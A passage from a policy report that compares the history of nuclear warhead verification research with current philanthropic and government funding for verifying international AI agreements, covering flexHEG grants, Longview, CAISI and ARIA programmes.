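A gamma-ray detector could check the first two. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and their relative strengths show the proportion of each isotope. To find the mass, a second detector counted neutrons that arrived close together. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. Combining that amount with the isotope ratio gives the total mass of plutonium. A computer behind the barrier compared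 the results with the agreed limits and showed the inspector a pass or a fail.

The barrier hid the data from inspectors, so they had to trust the equipment, which might show a pass whatever was in the container. The host worried that the equipment might secretly record or transmit the data. If the IAEA built the machine, the two states might need 18 months to examine it. The working group preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would take some away for inspection and keep the rest under seal until it used them.

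The group's experts built and demonstrated a prototype. In 2002 the group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This was a little generous, since Cliff and colleagues list two important questions the group had not settled: how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, and what they should do if an object failed the test.

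Neither question seems to have ended the project. Cliff and colleagues give several other reasons. The United States wanted to submit the plutonium cores of its warheads whole, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. The Americans also wanted both sides to submit roughly equal amounts in similar forms, but the two programmes did not match. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. In 2000 the two countries signed a separate agreement on disposing of plutonium, which took political attention away from the Initiative. New presidents with other priorities also took office in both countries.

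The project ended quite suddenly. In September 2001, the heads of the American and Russian nuclear ministries were still reviewing its progress with the IAEA's director general, according to an IAEA statement (2001). A year later it was over. The parties had put a great deal of staff time into it. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, counts 98 joint events over six years, while Cliff and colleagues count nearly 200 meetings. The final report covers the finances, but it was still confidential in 2010, so the cost is hard to establish.

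More money could have produced a better instrument and perhaps solved the tampering problem, but it would not have secured Moscow's permission to negotiate. Shea and Rockwood argue that the model verification agreement from this work could still be the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear powers. However, the technical documents were confidential too, so later researchers had to repeat some of the work.

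### Britain and Norway

Britain started its own research while the Trilateral Initiative was under way. The government announced a study in 1998 and gave it to the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes British warheads. AWE was taking old warheads apart and could measure them, which no university could do. Its researchers found that fairly simple instruments could detect the nuclear material in several types of warhead, though often only from within a few metres. They also found that someone with the raw data might work out parts of the design.

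AWE's researchers could take these measurements because they had security clearance, which foreign inspectors would not have. In 2002 AWE staged a mock inspection in the area where it assembles and dismantles warheads. AWE concluded that uncleared foreigners could have some access, but the inspection caused considerable disruption.

Norwegian experts who reviewed the research complained of "technological opportunism". They thought that the British had asked what existing methods could do, when they should have first set requirements based on what a verifier would need to know. The reviewers also noticed how little had been published about information barriers. Most of the discussion had taken place among government scientists in countries with nuclear weapons, and the reviewers warned that other countries might not trust the results.

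In 2007 Britain and Norway began to work together. The participants were the British Ministry of Defence, AWE and four Norwegian research institutes. VERTIC, a London research group that specializes in verification, was an independent observer. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded VERTIC's account of the work, which Cliff and colleagues wrote. The governments' own laboratories did the technical work, presumably at public expense.

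The partners designed an information barrier together and built two prototypes, one in each country. They used cheap standard parts wherever they could, so that either side could take the device apart and check it. After a measurement, the device showed a green or red light and deleted the data. It was simpler than the Trilateral device because it checked only whether a particular radioactive material was present, not its mass. That material was cobalt-60, which is easy to detect but is not part of a warhead's core, so building a working tool for real warheads would have been a different and harder project.

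The partners then rehearsed an inspection at a nuclear site in Norway. They invented a country called Torland, which had promised to dismantle ten bombs, and another called Luvania, which would send inspectors. To reduce the risk of leaking real secrets, the Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors. The inspectors negotiated the rules on a first visit in December 2008. They returned in June 2009 to follow one mock bomb from its arrival at the plant until its core was in storage.

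Much of what went wrong had little to do with the detectors. Torland had too few escorts, and inspectors were sometimes left alone with the containers. Under the rules, the host's staff were supposed to take all the measurements, but the inspectors took them because of a misunderstanding. A worker who had not heard about the exercise pulled on a sealed door and disturbed the seals. Vehicles were difficult to seal properly. Many of the British players had not read the document with the final details of the rules. Some of these problems would probably occur in a real inspection too, and building a better detector would not have revealed them.

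The exercise also left out some of the hardest parts of verification. The host did not try to cheat, although American organizers had included attempts at evasion in a similar exercise in the 1960s. The players only pretended to check the inspection equipment for tampering, because doing it properly was too difficult. How to do that check was one of the two questions the Trilateral group had left open seven years earlier.

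The two countries took about two years to develop and test their prototype, and by then Britain had been studying warhead verification for more than a decade. They had qualified staff and apparently enough money for the work. But they had no way to let the partner without nuclear weapons handle real warheads or real data, so they practised with substitutes. They also had no treaty deadline forcing them to turn the prototype into something an inspector could use.

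### Zero-knowledge verification

An information barrier measures secret information and then hides it. In 2014 the Princeton researchers Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret information. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

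Suppose both sides accept one warhead as genuine, and the host presents a second that is supposed to be identical. The inspector shines a beam of neutrons through each warhead onto a bank of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles that can be counted. The pattern of counts would ordinarily reveal the design, much like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly adds bubbles to each detector beforehand, so that the expected total is the same in every detector.

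If the agreed total is 10,000 and a detector behind a dense part should record 3,000 neutrons, the host preloads it with 7,000. Every detector behind a genuine warhead then ends up with about 10,000. Chance makes the counts vary by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), or 1%. The inspector sees a flat result with some noise and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If the object differs enough from a genuine warhead, some detectors' totals will be too high or too low.

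The host might try to cheat by preloading a bank of detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector chooses at random which bank goes behind the accepted warhead and which goes behind the other. A bank prepared for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it would give a visibly wrong result. If the host and inspector repeat the test *n* times with newly prepared detectors, the chance that the cheating goes undetected every time is 1/2^*n*, or about one in a thousand after ten rounds.

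A foundation grant helped start the Princeton group's project, and NNSA later provided larger sums, a fairly encouraging example of how small private grants can lead to government funding. In 2016 the group tested the method on blocks of steel and aluminium and could tell different arrangements apart. But the blocks are much simpler than warheads, and the method depends on both sides agreeing that the first warhead is genuine. To get further, the researchers would need access to a weapons plant and a government with a reason to use the method. No arms control treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that a warhead is real.

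### Was it all politics?

One could argue that research made little difference in any of these cases because governments verified agreements when they wanted agreements, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Cliff and colleagues point out that the 1991 treaty on strategic arms had elaborate verification rules, the 2002 treaty had none, and the 2010 treaty had strict rules again. Verification technology had not become worse in 2002. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an even clearer case. Its monitoring stations, which grew partly out of Vela's research, have detected North Korea's tests, but the treaty has never entered into force.

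The objection is strongest for the Trilateral Initiative, where the prototype worked and the governments lost interest. It also applies to the Joint Verification Experiment, because American officials knew how to measure yields on site before 1988, and what changed was Soviet policy. Doubts about verification can also be an excuse for opposing an agreement. York recalled that he and the president's science adviser spent 1959 and 1960 "knocking down all the claims" from people who wanted the United States to resume testing. Opponents can usually think of another way a country could cheat, and researchers sometimes discover methods that support their case.

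Still, research can make an agreement politically easier to reach. In the negotiations before the 1963 treaty, the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious underground events, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections there should be. They banned tests everywhere except underground. Better seismology would have left fewer events that might be either an earthquake or a bomb, and so fewer inspections to argue about. That might not have been enough for a full ban, but the political and technical obstacles were connected.

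Research also affects whether governments can use an opportunity while it lasts. The weapons laboratories could carry out the Joint Verification Experiment so soon after the Geneva talks because the United States had spent years developing the cable method for its own tests. The Trilateral Initiative took six years, and by the end neither Bill Clinton nor Boris Yeltsin was in office. American scientists had worked on information barriers in the 1980s. If by 1996 they had finished a version that Russia could trust, the two presidents might have had time to sign an agreement, though they might also have declined for other reasons.

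Politics affected the pace of research mostly by determining what researchers could access. Gorbachev could open a Soviet test site by giving an order, because the state owned it. The American, British and Russian governments also controlled the warheads, the plutonium and the laboratories with the expertise to handle them. Most advanced AI chips and data centres belong to private companies, so two governments that wanted to run a joint experiment might also need those companies' consent.

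## What philanthropic grant records show

From Project Vela onwards, governments paid for nearly all nuclear verification research, whereas private donors were among the first to fund AI verification research. Donors publish some of their grants, and those for core AI verification research total about $5 million. All of these grants date from 2024, and one donor provided more than 70% of the money. Donors have spent far more on related subjects, such as secure testing of AI models.

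### The flexHEG round

Most of the $5 million comes from a single round of grants for flexHEGs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds for wealthy donors, ran it in the second half of 2024. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the donors expected to pay out $4.1 million. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, put up $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, gave $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson gave $0.4 million. The grants were as follows, in thousands of dollars:

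| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
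| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| All recipients | 2,699 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,099 |

Tallinn supplied 66% of the total, all of it to companies. Two companies, Amodo and Earendil, received 63% of the total, and a third, TamperSec, brought the companies' share to 74%. The three companies received $333,000 from funders other than Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute gave only to universities and nonprofits, possibly because a charity can fund other charities with less paperwork.

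Four evaluators each estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional sum of money, and the donors stated how far they trusted each evaluator. SFF's software turned these numbers into proposed grants, which the donors could adjust. SFF designed the method to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This probably suits risky engineering, where a committee that has to agree may choose the safest proposal.

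In its call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for a secure processor that would check work against the agreed rules, and an interlock that would make every instruction pass through that processor before the main chip could run it. Other parts would detect tampering and disable the chip, with a separate power source to keep the protection working. The parties to an agreement could change the rules together through a cryptographically secure procedure, without replacing the hardware.

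SFF wanted documented prototypes within 12 months. It hoped to take components from technology readiness level 2–4, where an idea is on paper or on a laboratory bench, to level 6–7, where a prototype works in realistic conditions. This was ambitious, since Britain and Norway had needed about two years for their much simpler information barrier. SFF was willing to pay more for faster results and considered bonuses for teams that finished by agreed dates. By default, recipients had to publish their designs and code for anyone to use, except where this would help an attacker.

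The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has a small committee that approaches people instead of waiting for applications. SFF's *Initiative Committee* lists more of Tallinn's 2024 grants for flexHEG prototypes: $500,000 to the company Saturn Data, $200,000 to the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and $100,000 for work by Jacob Lagerros. The Lagerros entry appears twice, so there were either two grants or a clerical error. Tallinn therefore gave about $3.5 million or $3.6 million for flexHEGs that year, out of $4.9 million or $5.0 million from all three donors.

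### Longview's call for hardware proposals

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to spend a similar amount the next year. In Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until June 2025, it expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes of hardware-enabled mechanisms;
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit existing chips;
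- attempts to break new and existing security features;
- a new research organisation to build flexHEGs;
- workshops and conferences.

Longview preferred designs that could be in use within one to five years. In practice this meant firmware updates or add-ons for Nvidia's leading chips, since a new chip takes too long to design and manufacture.

Longview thought that a state willing to tamper openly probably couldn't be stopped, and that ordinary companies with no wish to cheat didn't need special hardware. The devices would be most useful against someone who would cheat only if the risk of discovery was low. Against that kind of opponent, a breakable device can still work if breaking it is expensive or leaves traces, and inspections and cameras can make up for some of its weaknesses.

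The flexHEG organisation alone could have used up the budget, because Longview was considering a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for it. The aim was a working flexHEG within two or three years. Longview did not yet have a team, so it asked for people who might found or join one. It also accepted 300-word expressions of interest without a full plan and offered to introduce applicants to possible collaborators. This suggests that Longview expected to find few ready-made teams, although a funder might do the same just to encourage applications.

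Only some of this work would count as core. Longview wanted it to help enforce American export controls, protect AI models from theft and verify international agreements. Its most detailed request was for a way to check where a chip is. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. The chip can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away along the cable. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could still reply from another machine.

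A treaty inspector could use this check to see whether declared chips have moved. But Longview mainly wanted it for export controls, which the United States enforces under its own law, so a grant for that purpose would be related to treaty verification but not part of it. Sensors that distinguish AI training from other computing are closer to what an arms control agreement would need.

Longview Philanthropy does not appear to have published the winners or the total it awarded. It probably made some grants, because it wrote in an account of its 2025 work that it had "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. It directed more than $50 million that year to more than 50 projects across all subjects, including AI and nuclear weapons.

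Some of the awards may have come from a private fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* says the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The page doesn't name them, but Longview offers a fuller report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. With no confirmed awards, the $2 million to $10 million is a planned amount and should not be counted in a total of money granted.

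Longview's grants may become harder to trace. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces that this smaller fund for the general public, which published annual reports, is closing after one last grant report. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants, at least one of them for discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Longview also held public calls in 2026 on other subjects, including its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* and a *Request for Proposals* on digital minds. It may still be funding verification hardware privately.

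### Grants from other funders

Other donors have funded techniques that a treaty might use, but usually for another purpose. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funded one such project at the University of Illinois. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* (2025) lists the grant at $615,000 over two years. Daniel Kang's group there works on proofs that a particular AI model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs would be useful to a treaty inspector, but the grant is adjacent to treaty verification because it funds evaluations in which a company cooperates with an outside tester.

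A much larger grant went to OpenMined, the nonprofit that took part in the British pilot of confidential safety evaluations. It funds evaluations of language models in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, a third-party copy of the funder's record, lists the grant at $10.9 million over two years. This adjacent grant is more than twice as large as all the published core grants together. Companies and governments already want to test models without exposing them, which may be one reason it was easier to fund.

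Some general grants probably pay for core research too. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford about $5.4 million over four years for a technical AI governance programme, including support for postgraduate students. The programme is part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and Trager work. These grants count as adjacent because their stated purpose is broader than verification, but without them there might be fewer verification papers.

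Tallinn has given similar support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 for the same Oxford initiative, $1.0 million for RAND's centre on technology and security policy, and $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works. Recommendations for that round totalled $34.3 million, more than eight times the flexHEG round. The 2025 round had no hardware track, and the published list does not include Amodo, Earendil, TamperSec or Saturn Data. They may not have applied, or may have found customers or investors.

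For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It added special rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but not for verification. A verification team would therefore have to compete with the other applicants in the main round.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has "verification" in its name but works mainly on auditing. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, it is trying to make outside audits of leading AI developers effective and universal. It doesn't carry out audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January towards a goal of $13 million. The full $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, including all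 other costs.

AVERI published a framework with four levels of assurance, the highest of which is meant to be good enough for an international treaty. Research aimed at that level would be core, but Kahn does not report how much of the budget it gets, so all of AVERI's funding is best treated as adjacent. AVERI's funders are more varied than those of the flexHEG round and include Coefficient Giving, several smaller foundations, individual donors and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that wants audits to check whether AI companies meet its standards. AI companies' customers and investors may want audits too, but there will be no similar demand for treaty verification until governments want a treaty.

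Tracking data centres is another borderline case. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and $22.7 million in October for general support. A good tracker could help a government decide where to look for undeclared sites. But the tracker grant counts as adjacent because Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, says its mission is a better shared understanding of AI and does not present the tracker as a way to enforce an agreement.

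The large new programmes mostly fund work other than verification. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million per project in 2026 for research on understanding and controlling risks from advanced AI. It is also a partner in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), which covers the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) plans to spend $100 million by 2031 on the security of emerging technologies. One of its three priorities is global governance, so verification might qualify, but Hewlett doesn't mention it. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth a little over $1 million, for AI evaluation, policy communications and coordination between organisations.

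The records include some small core projects. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a researcher asked for about $8,000 a month in 2026 to work on proofs of how much computing a training run used. An AI reviewer on the site called the budget modest but doubted that such proofs could ever be cheap enough for the largest models. The researcher had already received about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving, for career development rather than this project. Funding the new request would hardly change the total, but at that rate a year of work on a mathematical part of verification could cost less than $100,000.

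### What the records leave out

The published core total of about $5 million is too low if donors made private gifts for verification, and Longview's 2025 awards are the most likely example. A funder may have good reasons to keep a grant private. For example, a team that finds a flaw in a chip might not want to reveal it before the manufacturer can fix it. There may also be relevant grants under less obvious titles, since Coefficient Giving invites proposals on computing and AI governance.

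The total could also be too high, because SFF published recommendations rather than payments. It warned that some flexHEG grants might never be made if they proved difficult to complete. The Future of Life Institute's share is fairly certain, because its *2024 Grants* page mentions the round and marks that year's funds as allocated. In the 2025 round, more than a quarter of the $34.3 million was promised only as matches for other donors' gifts. MIRI would receive only $215,000 of its $1.6 million unless other donors also gave.

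SFF describes nearly all of the flexHEG grants as "general support" for an organisation or a project. Amodo could therefore spend its $1.2 million on salaries, equipment or rent, and the list does not show how much of the money Amodo has spent or what it has built.

Adding up every donor's grants can also count the same money twice. Tallinn gave Longview $700,000 in 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million that October. If Longview passed some of this on to a hardware project, the total would include both the original gift and Longview's grant. Because of such regranting, the field may depend on fewer independent donors than there are named funders.

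The most useful missing information is a record of refused applications, which would help show whether a lack of money limits the research. A funder that made two grants and rejected ten other good proposals for lack of money could publish the same list as a funder that received only two proposals and funded both. The flexHEG donors planned to give between $1 million and $4 million and ended up slightly above that range, so their evaluators evidently found enough projects they liked, but nobody has published how many they turned down.

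### Private donors as first payers

The strongest argument for letting private donors go first is speed. SFF closed applications for the flexHEG round on 6 October 2024 and expected to award the grants by the end of December. Longview promised to answer short proposals within a month and to decide within three months of receiving a full application. NNSA, by comparison, did not learn its fiscal year 2026 budget until nearly four months into that year.

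Private funding can be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ordinary rounds take six to eight months. For its 2026 main round, the fund set an application deadline in April and planned to pay by the end of the year. It can send small advance grants within about a month, which may be enough for a researcher to start.

Donors can also take political risks. When Tallinn and the others paid for flexHEG prototypes, no government was negotiating a treaty that needed them. A US agency that did the same might have to explain to Congress why it was developing ways to restrict American companies. Project Vela had a related problem, because it belonged to a department that wanted to continue nuclear testing. A foundation has no weapons programme or chip business to protect, but it may have strong opinions about AI, and people who disagree could suspect it of funding research that favours its own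 side.

The main argument against relying on donors is that their support may be short and narrow. SFF asked for prototypes in 12 months, but an engineer who leaves a chip company will probably want to know whether funding will continue into a second year. The flexHEG companies depended mostly on one man's money, and his later rounds had different priorities. AVERI also has to compete for staff. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that the AI companies often hire those who do.

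Test sites are less of a problem at first, because a foundation can buy a server, and a few million dollars is enough to build and attack a device that fits one. Running such devices in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips would cost far more, and the owner would have to accept the risk of interrupting its business. Longview recognized this limit and wrote that the big chipmakers might eventually design and manufacture the devices, and that outsiders could help with prototypes, technical questions and software.

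Private organisations have some influence on governments, at least friendly ones. Founders Pledge points out that the American, British and European bodies that test AI models rely on outside experts. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has adopted a volunteer-style coalition's format for recording test results. Founders Pledge gave that coalition only $63,000. But CAISI could adopt the format without a foreign rival's agreement. A foundation can't order a chipmaker to install a device for verifying a treaty, or promise another country access to an American data centre.

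The grant rules may make the technology harder for foreign governments to accept. In the flexHEG round, SFF could pay companies and individuals only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It could fund charities in other countries, but by 2026 it excluded those in countries "considered adversarial to the US", which presumably include China. Longview accepted applicants from anywhere, but it wanted some of the same technology to be used to enforce export controls, of which China is a main target. Chinese officials would have reason to distrust a device funded on these terms. Publishing the design would only partly reassure them, because they would still have to check that each manufactured device matched it.

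Private money seems well suited to early designs, cheap prototypes and attempts to break them, but less suited to the later years of testing and maintenance. Longview seems to have had a handover in mind, because it invited proposals to plan a larger, DARPA-style programme on tamper resistance. The Princeton group working on zero-knowledge warhead verification could move from private to NNSA funding because NNSA already had a budget for verifying warheads and staff who understood the problem.

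## What governments pay for: AI safety institutes and research agencies

No agency yet funds AI verification research the way NNSA funds nuclear verification research. Governments spend far more than private donors on related subjects, such as testing AI models and securing the software they run on. Two British programmes in these areas have more than £100 million combined. But public funding explicitly meant for checking agreements between rivals is hard to find, apart from the government-funded red team at Lucid Computing's test bed.

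### CAISI and NIST

CAISI, the American body closest to AI verification research, tests AI models and helps develop standards for them. It belongs to the standards agency NIST, for which Congress provided $1.85 billion in fiscal year 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the accompanying instructions, which told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, describes the $10 million as allocated to CAISI, but the instructions make that amount a maximum. NIST might also pay some of CAISI's staff from its general research budget, so $10 million is only an approximation of CAISI's funding.

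The money was slow to arrive. In March 2026, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan for the fiscal year that began in October, according to *Budget Updates and Discussion*, a presentation to the agency's advisers (Szakal, 2026).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. That is about $457,000 per person, almost the same as AVERI plans to spend per person on its auditing work. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. They would have to test new models from all the leading companies, write guidance and advise other agencies, so they would have little time to develop network taps even if Congress asked them to. The instructions for 2026 do not set aside any of the $10 million for core verification.

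Some members of Congress want to make CAISI's position more secure. The House letter urged appropriators in April to fully fund NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2027. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released in June, includes a section on CAISI.

### The British institute and other countries

UK AISI, the British counterpart of CAISI, runs a larger grant programme called the Alignment Project. Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. According to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several foundations and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also support it. The institute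 gave its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned another round for the summer. If the £27 million covers both rounds, the first 60 projects received less than £450,000 each on average. The announcement doesn't include the institute's own annual budget.

Alignment research is not core verification. It can make a model more reliable, but it does not give a foreign government any way to find out what that model's successor is being trained to do, or on how many chips. The Alignment Project is more useful as an example of organisation, because a government institute persuaded competing AI companies to support the same research fund. Its supporters include ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, so adding the two budgets together could count some money twice.

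Other governments do not seem to publish a figure for core verification, and many may spend nothing on it. Canada, Singapore, the European Union, the United States and Britain belong to a ten-member network of national AI institutes. IFP recommends that the network develop verification techniques together and cooperate with China, which has a similar institute but is not a member. The recommendation suggests that the members have not yet done much of this jointly.

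### Scaling Trust

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has £49.8 million to help AI agents deal safely with agents that work for somebody else. In one of ARIA's examples, before a delivery van drives down a street, its agent pays a small pollution fee to the residents' agents. The agents have to agree on terms, keep their owners' information private and prove they did what they promised. This resembles arms control on a tiny scale, and some technology might be useful for both.

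ARIA divides the programme into three tracks. The Arena is a public competition in which agents try to complete tasks without breaking their owners' security rules, while hostile agents try to make them fail. ARIA has set aside £8 million for prizes. It also offered a contract of up to £10 million to build the Arena, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The Tooling track pays for open-source agents and components, and the Fundamental Research track pays for theory and new security technology, including hardware. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for these two tracks.

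The most relevant part of the call is the research track's section on what ARIA calls cyber-physical primitives, which are basic tools for establishing trust in physical objects and measurements. ARIA planned to fund one research centre on this subject with £2 million to £3 million, and possibly some smaller projects with £100,000 to £300,000 each. It expected to fund no more than 12 small projects across the whole research track. The subject would therefore have received at most £6.6 million from this call, if all 12 projects had been about it, but a total nearer £3 million is more likely.

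A treaty inspector could use several items on ARIA's list, including a tamper-resistant sensor whose readings can be verified as genuine. Without such protection, an operator could feed a power meter a false signal or alter its readings on their way to the inspector.

Another is the physically unclonable function, which identifies an object by tiny random variations from its manufacturing. Before installing a chip, a verifier sends it test signals and records the responses, which depend on these variations. If the verifier later repeats some of the signals, another chip of the same model would respond differently, so the operator could not swap chips undetected. A chip can also use the variations to recreate its secret key each time it starts, so there is no stored key for a thief to extract. That would make it harder to fool the location check that Longview wanted.

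ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), also describes "verifiable forgetting". For example, a lender could examine a customer's finances and prove that it had deleted the data. Arms inspectors have a similar problem when they see secret information. IFP describes an "AI inspector" that would read a data centre's confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase what it had read.

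Verifying a treaty is harder than the problems ARIA has in mind. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but less secure than cryptography, so it suggests using hardware where little is at stake. For more important dealings it suggests cryptography, if the computation is small or the users can tolerate a large slowdown. Neither suggestion works for verifying a big training run, which is a very large computation with a great deal at stake and an owner who would not accept a large slowdown. Researchers at a new hardware centre might make progress on this problem, but ARIA is not asking them to work on it.

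ARIA's rules may also put off people who work on treaties. In its answers to applicants' questions (*Scaling Trust*, 2026), ARIA confirmed that hardware security was eligible but added that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that concentrated too much on safety would be at a disadvantage. It also said that biological security devices with no use for AI agents would fit better in a different funding scheme. A team with a tamper-proof power meter for data centres could still apply, but it would have to explain how the meter would help agents cooperate. All of Scaling Trust therefore counts as adjacent spending.

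Other ARIA rules would suit verification well. Teams must normally release their software under open-source licences, so a foreign government could examine it. ARIA prefers projects that spend more than half their budget in Britain, but it also funds teams abroad. It had earlier funded short exploratory projects, including a University of Cambridge study of cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data. Similar methods might help trace chips from factory to data centre.

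At least one verification company, Amodo Design, already earns money from the programme. ARIA's current programme page, *Scaling Trust*, lists it as one of three firms building the Arena. Amodo received $1.2 million in the flexHEG round, and the ARIA contract may help it keep its engineers between verification grants, as other projects help the national laboratories keep their specialists. The contract may also leave those engineers less time for verification. In February, ARIA expected to have the Arena running by the end of 2026. It now expects to open it early in 2027, a short delay that is presumably not due to a lack of money.

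ARIA now accepts applications year-round. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, one batch closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear by 30 November. ARIA expects to make only a few awards this way and may make none in some quarters.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has another £59 million for Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme is about using AI to prove that software and other critical systems work correctly. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, has done work closer to core verification, on hardware guarantees and on how to support "safety claims between untrusting parties".

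These proofs rely on formal verification. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program may and may not do. Someone then constructs a mathematical proof that the program can never break the specification, and a small separate program, the checker, checks every step. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, so two hostile governments could each run their own checker on the software inside a verification device.

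The main drawback of formal verification has been the amount of work it takes. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. ARIA thinks AI can now do much of this work, including the long search for a proof.

In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, offered £20 million. ARIA planned to give three to six teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify important software, and to pay a red team £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. No organisation could do both jobs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose the next target.

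Two of the suggested targets would be useful for checking AI chips. One is the chain of checks by which a computer starts up and proves what software it is running. The other is the software that runs AI models for customers, where ARIA wants guarantees that nobody can read or alter the models and data without permission. Secure boot and Confidential Computing have similar aims, so such proofs could remove some of their weaknesses. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, which would help foreign experts check them.

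However, ARIA deliberately limited the call to attacks made by sending data to a computer. It left out physical side channels, such as a chip's power use, which can leak secrets. It also left out tampering by suppliers and attacks that work by deceiving staff. A state that wanted to break a treaty could use all of these. It would control the building and might have months alone with the equipment. A verified program would be a good component for a treaty device, but someone else would have to protect the device from the state hosting it.

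The programme has also changed direction more than once. In late 2025 ARIA redirected one part of it, and later cancelled a planned call for industrial applications so that it could concentrate on cybersecurity. It explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. ARIA could turn to treaty verification just as quickly if a director made the case for it, but a verification team that needed five years of support could lose its funding if plans changed again.

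Britain is also paying for a test site that verification researchers might be able to use. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a £50 million commitment to the Scaling Inference Lab, where startups can test new AI hardware. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* promises at least £20 million more to expand it. This money is meant to help British chip companies prove their products and find investors, so it is only indirectly related to verification research. Verification researchers would mostly want to test, and sometimes break, the chips that large AI companies already use.

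### AI Forge and other American research programmes

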